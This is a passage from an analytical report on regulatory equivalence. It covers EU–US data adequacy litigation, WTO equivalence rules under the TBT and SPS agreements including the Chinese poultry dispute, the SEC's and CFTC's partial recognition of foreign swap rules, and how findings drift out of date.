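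EU law treats a legal remedy as one of the results a foreign system must deliver. The Charter allows limits on rights only if they respect each right's "essence". In Schrems I, the CJEU said that generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. It also said that a law giving individuals no legal remedy to see, correct or erase their data fails to respect the essence of the right to judicial protection. In Schrems II, the surveillance powers failed on proportionality, which involves weighing the intrusion against the purpose of the surveillance. Good rules on other subjects are not part of that assessment.

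So the test is still outcomes-based, but it sets a separate minimum for each of several outcomes. Beyond those minimums, a country has more freedom to differ from EU law. For example, the GDPR gives people a general right not to be subject to certain purely automated decisions. US law has no such general right, but EU judges accepted in 2025 that US rules for particular sectors, such as home loans and employment, gave essentially equivalent protection, according to SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework*.

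A right has to be put into words before a foreign system can be tested against it, and the wording matters as much as it did for the quarterly board report. The right to a remedy could be stated as "someone independent can overrule the agencies" or as "a court established by the legislature can overrule the agencies". The third US decision meets only the first wording.

### Latombe: a review court inside the executive

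In October 2022 President Biden issued Executive Order 14086, which set new limits on intelligence gathering. The Attorney General then issued a regulation establishing the Data Protection Review Court, which reviews how a civil liberties officer in the intelligence community has handled Europeans' complaints. On that basis the Commission adopted its third US decision, on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

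Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the adequacy decision for the Data Privacy Framework. He also sits on the board of France's data protection authority, but he sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). The court ruled against him on 3 September 2025. Pingen and Wahl (2025), in *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, summarise its reasoning, which the table lists beside the problems found in 2020.

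| Issue | Privacy Shield, as the CJEU saw it in 2020 | Data Privacy Framework, as the General Court saw it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk collection | No sufficiently clear limits | Only for validated priorities that targeted collection can't meet |
| Review by a judge | None for data collected in transit | Afterwards, by the review court |
| Who hears complaints | A State Department official | Judges appointed by the Attorney General after consulting an oversight board |
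| Protection from dismissal | No particular guarantees | Dismissal only for valid reasons |
| Legal basis | Executive commitments | Executive order and regulation |

The last row was awkward because the executive had again set up the body meant to check it. The General Court answered that adequacy requires equivalent safeguards, which a foreign country can provide through different institutions. Latombe also wanted a judge or independent authority to approve bulk collection in advance, but the court read Schrems II as requiring at least judicial review afterwards (Lewis Silkin, *Transatlantic trouble*, 2025).

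The judgment confirms that US protection was adequate when the Commission adopted the decision, as the Maltese regulator (IDPC) noted in *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025). It is therefore less reassuring about current protection than it looks. The General Court relied partly on the oversight board, which it considered independent in practice, but President Trump had removed the board's Democratic members in January 2025, eight months before the judgment. In Schrems I, the CJEU had said that courts must also take account of events after a decision is adopted.

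Procedure probably explains the difference. EU courts normally judge a direct action for annulment, like Latombe's, on the facts when the measure was adopted, while Schrems I reached the Court as a question from a national court. Still, this means no court has yet ruled on whether the framework is adequate today.

### The appeal and the FTC's independence

Latombe appealed to the CJEU on 31 October 2025 on four grounds. They concern the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges, the court's creation by executive act, the lack of prior authorisation for bulk collection, and the President's power to secretly update the purposes for which bulk collection is permitted (Official Journal of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025).

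On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may remove FTC commissioners without cause. This created a new problem for the framework, because the FTC still enforces the promises that companies make under it, and the European Commission's decision had cited the commissioners' protection from removal. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, a letter to the Commission, European Data Protection Board chair Talus (2026) called independent supervision "one of the key elements" of adequacy and asked for a close assessment. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by Schrems's organisation noyb, goes further and calls for the Commission to withdraw the decision.

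EU and US officials see little practical effect. Alex Greenstein of the Commerce Department said that the FTC can and must still enforce the law, and that most complaints end with the company, a dispute body or an arbitrator, long before they reach the FTC (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026). That is a reasonable answer if independence is only a means to good enforcement. Max Noll disagrees, treating an independent supervisor as a precondition for adequacy (*Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows*, Verfassungsblog, 2026). Noll has the stronger legal argument, since the Charter itself requires an independent authority to supervise data protection. But the CJEU hasn't decided how independent a foreign privacy regulator must be.

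The ruling probably does less damage to the review court. Christakis, Propp and Swire argue in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that the Supreme Court stopped Congress from restricting the President's removal power but left the executive free to restrict itself. The judges' protection comes from the Attorney General's regulation, which binds the executive while it remains in force. On this reading, a safeguard that critics considered weak because no statute supported it has outlasted the FTC's statutory one. noyb replies that the President can change the underlying order at any time. Both points can be true, but deciding whether a country "ensures" protection requires taking noyb's into account.

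By mid-November 2026 the framework was still in force and had more than 3,700 participants. The Commission said it was still assessing the FTC question, Latombe's appeal was pending, and Schrems had announced a new challenge but had not filed it.

If the CJEU strikes the framework down, the effect on EU–US transfers will depend largely on its reason. Most of these transfers already use standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. The clauses survived Schrems II (CJEU, *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250*, 2020). They don't depend on the FTC, so Christakis and colleagues expect them to survive a ruling that the FTC lacks independence. A ruling against the surveillance safeguards would threaten the clauses too, because a contract doesn't bind an intelligence agency.

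### Stricter than financial equivalence

The Commission has wide discretion over financial equivalence but less over privacy. In Schrems I, the CJEU held that the importance of the right to privacy and the number of people affected reduce the Commission's discretion, and that judicial review should be strict.

Courts have scrutinized the financial findings far less closely. The trade associations' suit against the CFTC didn't test whether the foreign rules were good enough, and no court has struck down any of the US or EU financial findings discussed so far on the ground that the foreign regime was too weak.

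Access to the courts matters as much as the standard they apply. Anyone whose data a company might send abroad can complain to a national regulator, which must examine the complaint diligently even if the Commission has already found the country adequate. The regulator can't overrule the Commission. But if it rejects the complaint, the individual can go to a national court, and if it agrees with the complaint, the regulator must be able to bring the case to court itself. A court that shares the doubts must refer the question to the CJEU, which alone can strike down the Commission's adequacy decision. A bank customer or taxpayer put at risk by a weak foreign swaps regime has no comparable route, and probably doesn't know about the risk.

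All this strictness comes from the courts. The Commission approved two arrangements that the courts later struck down, and it was presumably under the same pressure as financial regulators to keep trade moving. Court review was also slow. Safe Harbour lasted 15 years and the Privacy Shield four, and both cases depended on one complainant's persistence.

### Does the EU ask more of others than of its members?

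American critics have long complained of a double standard. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, several of which run their own large surveillance programmes. Christakis and colleagues compare the US review court with France's intelligence oversight commission and Germany's G10 Commission, which are also quasi-judicial bodies. It seems odd to fault the United States for lacking a kind of court that France and Germany don't always use.

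The usual reply is that member states face limits too. In October 2020, less than three months after Schrems II, the CJEU ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* that EU law applies when a member state makes telecoms companies keep data for national security purposes, and the court restricted the practice. All member states are also subject to the European Court of Human Rights, which has set conditions for bulk interception.

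That reply answers only part of the complaint. When a member state's agency taps a cable itself, without requiring anything of a company, the data protection rules applied in *La Quadrature du Net* don't apply, and the agency is subject to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The CJEU measured similar American collection against the EU Charter, which can be more demanding. The consequences also differ. A foreign country can lose its adequacy decision, while a member state that breaks the rules may lose in court but keeps its data flows, because the GDPR forbids other members to restrict them on privacy grounds.

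Some European critics make the opposite complaint about Latombe. According to Pingen and Wahl, data protection groups say that the General Court let the United States offer weaker guarantees of judicial independence than the CJEU has demanded of Poland.

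## Equivalence of technical regulations in WTO law

Trade law partly addresses double standards of this kind, at least for food. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers two agreements on accepting foreign product rules in place of domestic ones. Both concern goods, so neither governed the decisions on swaps and clearinghouses.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers technical regulations, which are compulsory product requirements, such as safety specifications and labels. The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS) covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from contaminated food, diseases and pests.

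### Two duties of different strength

Article 2.7 of the TBT Agreement requires members to "give positive consideration" to accepting different foreign regulations as equivalent, "provided they are satisfied" that these "adequately fulfil the objectives of their own regulations". Article 4 of the SPS Agreement (reproduced in the WTO's *Major Decisions and Documents*, 2018) requires members to accept different foreign measures if the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importer's "appropriate level" of protection.

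| | TBT Article 2.7 | SPS Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Consider acceptance | Accept |
| Benchmark | The objectives of the importer's regulations | The importer's appropriate level of protection |
| Proof | The importer must be "satisfied"; the article doesn't say who has to prove what | The exporter must demonstrate equivalence objectively |

An importing member could probably meet its duty under the TBT Agreement by seriously considering a request for equivalence and then refusing it. Under the SPS Agreement, it must accept the foreign measure once the exporting member has proved that the measure is equivalent. The European Commission makes no such commitment in finance.

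The "appropriate level of protection" is the amount of risk a country is prepared to accept. Each country chooses its own, but it must consider scientific evidence and economic factors and avoid arbitrary differences in how it treats comparable risks.

Article 4 also doesn't make acceptance depend on reciprocity. *United States* (Regan 2012), a legal scholar's essay on a dispute over Chinese poultry, argues that an importer may not make recognition of a better foreign standard conditional on recognition of its own. The Commission set roughly that condition for US clearinghouses when it linked its finding to CFTC deference.

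### From the target to the judgement

The WTO's SPS Committee adopted a decision on how to apply Article 4 in 2001 and later added clarifications. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international body that sets food standards, followed with more detailed guidance in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Guidelines on the Judgement of Equivalence of Sanitary Measures* (2003). Together they describe this sequence:

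1. The exporting country identifies the rule it wants to replace and asks what the rule is for.
2. The importing country explains the rule's purpose, the risk it addresses and the level of protection it is meant to achieve. It supplies the risk assessment behind the rule, or a justification based on an international standard.
3. The importing country specifies "as precisely as possible" an objective basis of comparison, which is a yardstick for both countries' measures.
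4. The exporting country submits its evidence and gives the importing country reasonable access to inspect and test.
5. The importing country judges the evidence, raises any concerns early and gives reasons if it refuses.

The importing country should normally respond to a request within six months, though the decision sets no deadline for the final judgement. The two countries are supposed to discuss the yardstick "with a view to reaching agreement", but the importing country specifies it. The drafters removed the reference to reaching agreement at one session, according to a report published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, but the 2003 text includes it.

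Regan uses milk as an example of a comparison that can work well. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the importer requires producers to heat milk to 72°C for 15 seconds, which achieves five tenfold reductions in the target bacteria and leaves one in 100,000 alive. The exporter's producers heat milk to 67°C for 180 seconds. If laboratory tests show that a tenfold reduction takes 30 seconds at that temperature, the exporter's method achieves six (180 ÷ 30) and leaves one in a million alive. A rule-by-rule assessor would record the wrong temperature, even though the exporter's method leaves fewer bacteria alive than the importer's.

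Many food rules don't allow such a calculation. The Codex guidelines call for quantitative comparison mainly for specific requirements, such as processes and laboratory tests. For "infrastructure", which includes food law and enforcement systems, they call for a qualitative comparison, for example of whether the legislation can "achieve broad food safety goals". This standard is about as loose as the SEC's test for risk control.

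Article 4 itself also has a gap, because a country's stated level of protection can be higher than its own rule achieves. In the milk example, the importer might declare that it accepts only one survivor in ten million, which neither country's method achieves. On one reading of the text, it could then turn away foreign milk that is safer than its own. *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (Delev and Greaves Siew, 2024) rejects this reading, citing the negotiating history and the agreement's aim of limiting harm to trade. The SPS Committee also says that an importer "should recognize both measures as equivalent" if the foreign one has the same effect as its own. This partly addresses the problem of double standards, although "should" is weaker than Article 4's "shall".

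### The US assessment of Chinese poultry

The United States admits poultry only from countries whose inspection systems it considers equivalent to its own. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, makes the assessment. It reviews an exporting country's documents, inspects its system on site and publishes a proposed rule for comment. Once the rule is final, the country submits a list of approved plants. FSIS's explanation of this process draws partly on a draft of the Codex guidelines.

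China applied in April 2004. The dates below come from Regan and from METI (2011), Japan's trade ministry.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2005 | FSIS reports faults in processing and slaughter plants and proposes to inspect the slaughter plants again |
| November 2005 | FSIS issues a second report and proposes a limited approval |
| April 2006 | FSIS publishes the final rule: Chinese plants may export processed poultry if the birds were slaughtered in the United States or another approved country |
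| June 2006 | FSIS makes a preliminary finding that China's inspection of its own slaughtered birds is equivalent, but does not publish it officially |
| December 2007 | Congress bars FSIS from spending money on a rule to admit Chinese poultry |
| March 2008 | China sends its list of plants |
| March 2009 | Congress renews the spending ban until the end of September, in a provision known as Section 727 |

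The assessment took two years and produced a mixed result because FSIS judged processing and slaughter separately. FSIS also examined how China's system worked in practice, whereas the CFTC relied in 2013 on applicants' descriptions of foreign law.

The target was very general, however. US law requires imported poultry to be "healthful, wholesome, fit for human food" and unadulterated, which the US government summed up as "safe". That standard doesn't set an acceptable rate of contamination or a limit on the number of faulty plants. The procedure Regan outlines doesn't require FSIS to compare contamination rates in the two countries. An exporter can't calculate in advance whether it will pass, although it can correct the faults that inspectors find.

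Congress may have intervened because it thought FSIS had been too lenient. In 2007 pets in the United States died after eating food made with contaminated Chinese ingredients, and the following year melamine turned up in Chinese infant formula. International bodies had also criticised China's food controls. Little of this evidence concerned poultry, but Regan thinks it reasonable to suspect that a system with so many other failures might have problems with poultry too.

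### What the WTO panel decided

China challenged the spending ban, Section 727, at the WTO. The United States argued that the ban was part of an equivalence regime and that, if SPS rules applied to it at all, only Article 4 did. This mattered because other articles require a risk assessment and scientific evidence, and Congress had not based the ban on a risk assessment.

The panel rejected the argument in 2010, relying partly on the committee's 2001 decision. The panel said that the decision "does not determine the scope of Article 4" but shows how members understand the article's relation to the rest of the agreement. On that understanding, measures within an equivalence regime can also be subject to other provisions, such as those on science and discrimination. The panel added that if the agreement's rules on approval procedures didn't apply, a country could announce an equivalence regime,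 ignore every application and be immune from complaint.

According to InforMEA's summary, the panel found that the ban broke several SPS provisions, including those on risk assessment and discrimination, as well as general trade rules against discrimination and import prohibitions. The panel did not decide whether China's inspection system was equivalent to the American one. The case shows that a country can't avoid its other duties by calling a measure part of an equivalence regime, but it gives little guidance on how good an exporter's evidence must be. The United States complained that the relationship between Article 4 and the other provisions needed "a more careful analysis", according to the WTO (2010).

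By then Congress had already changed its policy in the next agriculture budget, which let FSIS spend money on the Chinese poultry rule if certain conditions were met, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Poultry Dispute*.

Regan's main criticism concerns the burden of proof. He distinguishes a facilitative regime, in which a finding of equivalence makes trade easier but producers can also gain access another way, from an exclusionary one, in which no producer can export until its country has been found equivalent. The US poultry regime is exclusionary, so even a safe Chinese plant could not qualify on its own. Regan doubts that Article 4 was meant to let an importing country exclude every producer in another country, without giving reasons, just because that country had not yet proved equivalence.

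The distinction between facilitative and exclusionary schemes is also useful outside food. Substituted compliance for swap dealers is facilitative, because a dealer from a country without a finding can still follow the US rules. EU recognition of clearinghouses is exclusionary, because it depends on a finding about the home country. Making the applicant prove its case is easier to justify under a facilitative scheme, where a mistaken refusal raises the applicant's costs but does not exclude it.

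### Why countries seldom use Article 4

Delev and Greaves Siew found only 11 notifications of equivalence recognition to the SPS Committee by January 2024: eight from the United States and one each from the Dominican Republic, New Zealand and Panama. They also give a figure of 36 recognition decisions since 1995, so many decisions are probably not notified. Both numbers are small for an agreement in force for 29 years.

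Countries have shown interest in equivalence even though they rarely use it. Of the 575 trade concerns members had raised in the committee, 57 involved equivalence, and developing countries had brought 23 of those against developed countries.

One reason is the cost to the exporter of producing scientific evidence that satisfies a foreign regulator, which may prefer different measurements or give the same data less weight. For a single product, following the importer's rule may be cheaper. The SPS Committee acknowledged in its decision that there may be "less resource-intensive and time-consuming" ways to increase trade.

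Importing countries also have reasons to be cautious. If they recognize one country's regulations as equivalent, others can ask for the same treatment on similar evidence, because the agreement forbids arbitrary discrimination. Domestic producers may lobby against new competitors. Article 4 requires members to hold talks on equivalence agreements if another member asks, but does not require them to conclude one.

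Delev and Greaves Siew argue that Article 4 in effect gives importers a right to refuse unless the exporter proves its case. This describes the text fairly, but it can't be the whole explanation, since an exporter with good enough proof would still win. The importer also judges the proof, and Delev and Greaves Siew suggest that a WTO panel would probably review only whether it did so in good faith. They propose building more trust between regulators, for example through joint inspections and regular contact.

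Better guidance might help a little. Christophe Leprêtre of the law firm Keller and Heckman reports that a Codex committee has been merging three texts on equivalence, including the 2003 guidelines, but sent the draft back for more work in September 2024 and planned to meet next in October 2026. Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Main Outcome of the 49th meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* does not list the merged text among those adopted in July 2026.

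### Stating the target and assigning the burden

One way the SPS procedure improves on the financial assessments is that the importer has to state its target before it sees the exporter's evidence. The CFTC sometimes broadened an objective when it made its finding. An importer that has already told the exporter "no more than one survivor in 100,000" would find it harder to loosen or tighten that target later.

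Article 4 also puts the burden of proof on the exporter, so the importer can refuse recognition when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose an importer's target is that no more than 10 per cent of chicken carcasses carry salmonella, and the exporter tests 100 carcasses and finds it on 8. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent, so the result does not show whether the exporter meets the target. If the importer had to prove that the foreign system was inadequate, it would have to accept the system on this evidence. Under Article 4 it can refuse until the exporter provides stronger evidence, for example by testing more carcasses. If the exporter found salmonella on 80 out of 1,000, the plausible range would narrow to about 6.5 to 9.8 per cent, which is below the limit.

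Both advantages depend on a clearly defined target. In a 1998 case about Australian limits on salmon imports, the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, held that a country may state its level of protection in words instead of numbers. It also said the country may not do so with "such vagueness or equivocation" that nobody can apply the agreement's rules. If a country states no level, or states it too vaguely, a panel can infer one from the measures the country uses.

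The poultry case shows that this safeguard is unreliable. Both sides and the panel accepted "safe" as precise enough to work with. Yet when the panel considered discrimination, it inferred from the ban, rather than from the word "safe", that the United States wanted almost no risk from Chinese poultry. When it considered whether a less restrictive measure would have been enough, it said it couldn't tell which of the two targets applied. It also lacked the information to decide whether the normal FSIS procedure would have achieved either one. Regan would use the stated target or the one achieved, whichever is less protective, which would at least stop an importer from demanding more than it has asked for or already gets. That works only if someone can rank the two, which would be harder for a duty to publish information, because the intended result may be that readers understand something.

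Some targets are clear but hard to measure. The dispute over Chinese poultry was largely about whether China enforced its own rules, and Regan points out that laboratory methods can't determine this. The obvious evidence is inspectors' reports and records of past failures, which an importer can assess carefully and impartially. But they don't provide a number to compare with a limit, so it is much less clear when an exporter has "objectively" demonstrated that it meets the target.

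## Recognising part of a foreign regime

Financial and data regulators sometimes accept only part of a foreign regime, as FSIS did with Chinese poultry. How finely they divide it affects how much they have to prove and how many sets of rules a firm has to follow.

| What the regulator recognises | What it has to establish | What the firm has to run |
|---|---|---|
| The whole regime | The foreign rules are good enough on every subject, or strong enough overall to make up for any gaps | Its home rules |
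| A category, such as recordkeeping | The foreign rules in that category are good enough taken together | Home rules in the recognised categories, host rules in the others |
| A single rule | Foreign law achieves the purpose of that rule | Both sets of rules, sometimes within one department |
| Only some firms | The foreign law or supervision it relies on really covers those firms | Home rules, for as long as the firm stays in the group |

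A regulator can combine a limit on firms with any of the other three units. For example, the SEC's French order recognises certain categories of rules, but only for firms in the French market regulator's top supervisory tier.

### The mixed rulebook

Schwartz warned in 2013 that the CFTC's "mix-and-match approach" would probably leave many firms following parts of the US rules and parts of a foreign regime. Firms didn't yet know which parts, because the CFTC didn't issue its determinations until December. The determinations proved him right. For instance, firms following EU risk-management rules still had to file the US quarterly reports.

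Besides doing the extra work, a firm that follows some rules from each of two regimes has to make sure they fit together, because the rules within one regime usually share definitions, deadlines and records.

The Futures and Options Association, a London trade body, raised a similar concern about the SEC's plans. According to the SEC's 2016 release on business conduct rules, the association proposed that if a significant portion of a foreign regime was comparable, the SEC should presume that the rest was too. This would let a firm keep a single rulebook, but the SEC would be accepting rules it had not assessed, or had assessed and found too weak. For example, good capital rules are poor evidence that a country also protects pension funds from being sold unsuitable swaps.

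The argument for assessing a foreign regime in parts is that a gap in one area need not block recognition of the rest. In its initial proposal, the SEC (2013) planned to assess four categories separately: duties of dealers, reporting of trades, clearing, and trading on platforms. A country that passed the assessment in only three categories would still get recognition for those three.

Some US duties may also have no foreign counterpart. The SEC expected this problem with its rules on political contributions and on "special entities", a group that includes cities and pension plans. If it could recognise only whole regimes, it would have to give up those protections or refuse recognition to nearly every country.

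Assessing a foreign regime in small parts also appeals to people who want less recognition. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy coalition, told the SEC that judging outcomes was likely to be "far more subjective" than comparing rules point by point. A group of US senators wanted the CFTC to assess foreign rules requirement by requirement and to presume that they were not comparable until someone proved otherwise.

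A sensible compromise is to assess duties together when they depend on each other. In 2013 the SEC said it expected to make one finding for a group of related requirements, and it planned to consider capital and margin alongside risk management, records and supervision. The Institute of International Bankers supported judging internal controls together because a single supervisor commonly oversees them. The SEC's later orders divide these subjects more finely.

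### All of the business or none of it

The SEC also limits how a firm can use a finding. The limit depends on whether the US rule is entity-level (about the whole firm) or transaction-level (about individual trades).

Under the SEC's French order, entity-level rules include those on capital, margin, risk management, supervision and most recordkeeping. They also include some rules that seem to concern single trades, such as those on trade acknowledgments and trading documentation. For each of these sets of rules, a dealer must use either substituted compliance or the US rules for all its security-based swap business that is subject to the relevant French and EU requirements.

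Transaction-level rules are mainly duties that protect a counterparty, such as disclosing risks and recommending only suitable trades. For these rules, a dealer can follow French law in some of its business and US law in the rest.

Suppose a Paris dealer has 600 swaps with European clients and 400 with American ones, all subject to French law. It can't manage the risks of the 600 under French rules and those of the 400 under US rules. But it can give some American clients the disclosures that French law requires and others the US disclosures.

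In its 2016 release, the SEC explained why supervision, conflict-of-interest and compliance-officer duties cover a dealer's entire swap business, including foreign trades. A conflict that begins in the foreign business can bias the firm's judgement elsewhere, so controls on only some trades would not work. The SEC was explaining the reach of its own rules, but the same reasoning counts against splitting a firm's controls between two countries' laws. A disclosure duty is easier to split because each client can receive a full set of protections under one law or the other.

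The danger of recognising only part of a foreign regime is clearest with capital rules. Suppose a dealer has $100 million of capital, and either country's rules would require $120 million for all its trades. If it could put half the trades under each country's rules, it might need only $60 million for each half, and it could count the same $100 million toward both requirements. It would then meet both while holding $20 million less than either country would require for the whole business.

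A dealer can still end up following more than one country's law under the all-or-none rule, because it chooses separately for each set of entity-level requirements. It can follow US law on risk management, for example, and French law on trading documentation. For any business that French law doesn't cover, such as trades at a branch outside the EU, it must follow US law or qualify under another of the SEC's orders. The SEC's Swiss order applies the same all-or-none rule but covers only entity-level requirements, so Swiss dealers don't get the more flexible half of the scheme.

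Entity-level treatment can also turn a small gap in recognition into a large burden. The SEC's original proposal for Germany would have accepted EU and German law on trading documentation but still required certain US disclosures. These concern whether either party is a US-insured bank or a financial company under US law, and whether a special US procedure for winding up failed financial companies might apply. SIFMA pointed out that the documentation rule covers the whole firm, including its swaps with non-US counterparties. A Frankfurt dealer might therefore have had to discuss US insolvency law in its contract with an Italian insurer. The later French order requires these disclosures only for US counterparties, which removes most of the burden and loses little protection.

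Trade groups had a related complaint about France. Where US documentation rules still applied to trades with non-US clients, dealers would need those clients' written agreement, and the groups asked for an extra year to get it. The SEC refused, noting that firms had known the compliance date since February 2020.

### Recognising only some firms

The European Commission's adequacy decisions for Canada and the United States cover only some organisations in each country. The Canadian decision, from 2001, applies to organisations subject to PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for commercial activity. A European company can rely on it to send customer data to a software firm in Toronto, but would need another legal basis, such as standard contractual clauses, to send the data to a Canadian government department.

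Canadian law determines which organisations are in the recognised group, while American companies choose whether to join the Data Privacy Framework. The Commission could therefore recognise protection in the United States even though the country has no general federal privacy law. It had to assess the framework's principles and whether US authorities would enforce a company's promise to follow them.

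This approach moves some of the work to companies. A European sender has to check that the American recipient is in the framework, and the recipient has to renew its certification every year. The approach also can't fix problems outside the companies' control, such as the surveillance powers that helped bring down the Privacy Shield.

In finance, the CFTC's 2026 capital order covers a single dealer in Paris. The SEC instead makes findings for a class of firms or a whole jurisdiction, according to its *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*. Similar firms in the same country can then rely on the finding without applying, though a refusal applies to them too. This avoids a separate assessment for each firm, but an order for one firm lets the regulator examine that firm's actual position. For example, the CFTC could see which of three possible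 capital minimums applied to the Paris dealer.

### Three duties out of five

Counting the recognised rules can give a misleading idea of how much work a firm saves. Suppose a foreign dealer owes five duties under US law:

- confirm each trade
- compare its records with its trading partners'
- resolve disputes about what a trade is worth
- report large disputes to the regulator
- report its total exposure every quarter

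Each of the five duties takes 100 hours a year. All five use a database of trades in the format that US rules require, and maintaining that database takes another 500 hours. The dealer must also follow its home rules, so all 1,000 hours are extra work.

The US regulator now recognises the home rules on the first three duties. The dealer spends 100 hours a year checking which country's rule applies to what. The result depends on whether the dealer can prepare the two remaining reports from records it already keeps at home.

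| Extra hours a year | Nothing recognised | Three recognised; reports need the US database | Three recognised; reports can use home records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the duties | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| US-format database | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Checking which rule applies | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 300 |
| Saving | – | 20% | 70% |

The regulator has recognised 60 per cent of the duties in both cases, but the saving is more than three times as large when the dealer can close the database. If the dealer has to keep the database, recognition saves 300 hours of work on the duties, so a dealer that needed more than 300 hours for the checking would save time by ignoring the finding and following US law throughout.

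A regulator could therefore help a firm more by accepting home-format records for the two reports than by recognising a fourth duty. If it recognised the rule on reporting disputes, the dealer would save another 100 hours but would still need the whole database for its quarterly exposure report. Accepting home-format records would let the dealer close the database and save 500 hours.

Supervision is a shared system of this kind. The SEC's order for Germany lets a dealer use its home arrangements for internal supervision and its compliance officer, but those arrangements must also promote compliance with the remaining US requirements and the order's conditions. The dealer's compliance staff therefore still need to know a good deal of US law, however many individual duties the SEC has recognised.

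### Costs and take-up

The best cost figures are for applications. The SEC estimated that each request would take 80 hours of in-house lawyers' time. It divided the eligible requirements into three groups, so a firm seeking recognition in all three would need 240 hours. It also allowed for an average of 200 hours of outside legal advice at $584 an hour, or about $117,000. These are staff estimates, and a foreign regulator often applies on its firms' behalf.

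There is much less evidence on the cost of running a mixture of rules. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours lighter regulation, predicted that the SEC's 2013 proposal would impose "great costs" on firms trying to work out which requirements applied to which transactions. This is the checking cost in the example, but we can't tell from a prediction whether it is closer to 100 hours or 1,000.

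Firms appear to expect some benefit from partial recognition. Loon (2025), in *Security-Based Swap Dealer Statistics*, counted 53 dealers registered with the SEC at the end of 2024, 30 of them based outside the United States. Every dealer eligible for substituted compliance had stated an intention to use it. Stating an intention is easy, and a dealer can use an order for some sets of rules and not others, so these statements are better evidence of whether partial recognition is worth having than of how much work it saves.

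Loon found that 46 of these 53 firms had also registered with the CFTC or were doing so, which must include at least 23 of the 30 foreign dealers. A European bank may therefore have to combine its home rules with the remaining parts of two sets of US rules, and the two agencies have divided up the same European law differently. ISDA and SIFMA (2026), which represent such dealers, complained that differences between the agencies' rules add cost and complexity "without any commensurate regulatory benefit".

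The SEC's orders also leave out some of the countries where foreign dealers are based. By main address, 21 of the 30 foreign dealers were in the five countries that have an order, six were in Canada, and one each was in Australia, Ireland and Sweden. The Irish and Swedish dealers are subject to much of the same EU law that the SEC has accepted for France, Germany and Spain. ESMA had asked the SEC to assess the EU as one jurisdiction, because EMIR applies directly in every member state. But the SEC's findings also depend on national supervision and on cooperation agreements with the supervisors, so an Irish dealer can't rely on the French order even where it follows the same EU rule.

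## Keeping a finding valid when the foreign rules change

A regulator that recognises foreign law, in whole or in part, compares two sets of rules as they stand on a particular day. Regulatory drift is any later change on either side that may make the regulator's finding wrong. Legislatures amend statutes, supervisors get new budgets and priorities, and firms start selling new products, so some drift is almost certain within a few years.

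### Four kinds of drift

| What changes | Example | Rule-by-rule assessment | Outcomes-based assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foreign text | A country repeals its duty to confirm trades | Finds the gap when someone rereads the matched provision | May miss it if the stated purpose is broad |
| Foreign enforcement | The supervisor stops inspecting dealers | Finds nothing, because the text is the same | Can find it, if the assessor checks practice |
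| The home rules | The home regulator adds a duty | Finds at once that the new duty has no foreign match | Has to ask whether the purpose has changed or only the means |
| The regulated activity | Dealers move into a product that neither set of rules was written for | Finds nothing, because the two texts still match | Can find it, if the assessor asks whether the rules still work |

A rule-by-rule assessor already has a list of matched provisions and can check it against the current law, but that check won't reveal weaker enforcement or new products. An outcomes-based assessor is more likely to notice them, though only by looking again at what supervisors and firms are doing, which takes more work than rereading a statute.

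Enforcement can weaken without any public sign. The SEC has said that a positive finding would be difficult if a foreign authority supervised its dealers' local business but not their cross-border business. An authority could end up supervising only local business by reassigning a few inspectors.

A regulator can protect a finding by writing a trigger into it, as the SEC did when it tied its French order to a dealer's supervisory tier. The European Commission's exemption for certain US farm contracts has a similar trigger for changes in the market.

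Changes in foreign rules can also strengthen a doubtful finding. In 2013 the CFTC found that Australian law required an independent risk unit, although the provision it cited didn't apply to every bank. The CFTC did not rely on a draft Australian standard that, according to its notice, was due to take effect on 1 January 2015. If that standard took effect as drafted, the CFTC could have given the same finding a stronger legal basis by reviewing it about a year later.

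### The CFTC's four-year promise

In its July 2013 guidance, the CFTC promised to re-evaluate each determination within four years and reissue it, with or without conditions. For the determinations it made in December 2013, the deadline was December 2017.

The CFTC appears to have missed the deadline. When it published its new cross-border rule in September 2020, it listed the 2013 notices as still effective and cited the original versions. It said it might re-evaluate them "in due course", dropping the four-year limit without setting a new one. The swaps association ISDA had asked it to revisit the findings using a holistic method. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an advocacy group, wanted stricter treatment and argued that deference should not last indefinitely.

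The date mattered for the EU findings because they relied heavily on MiFID, which the EU replaced with a new directive in January 2018, a week after the four years ran out. The CFTC knew in 2013 that MiFID might be repealed, since its guidance that year cited the proposal. EU law treats references to the old directive as references to the new one, but that rule doesn't apply to a US agency's notice. The new directive was generally stricter, so the findings were probably still right. But dealers were relying on a comparison with a law that was no longer in force, and the CFTC's 2020 statement kept the findings in effect without a new comparison.

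The CFTC also expected applicants to report material changes, including changes in supervision, and warned that its finding might then no longer be valid. But many applicants were banks or their trade associations, which had a reason not to report changes that weakened the basis for their own relief. Dealers also couldn't tell from the warning which changes would invalidate a finding, or whether it could become invalid before the CFTC made a decision.

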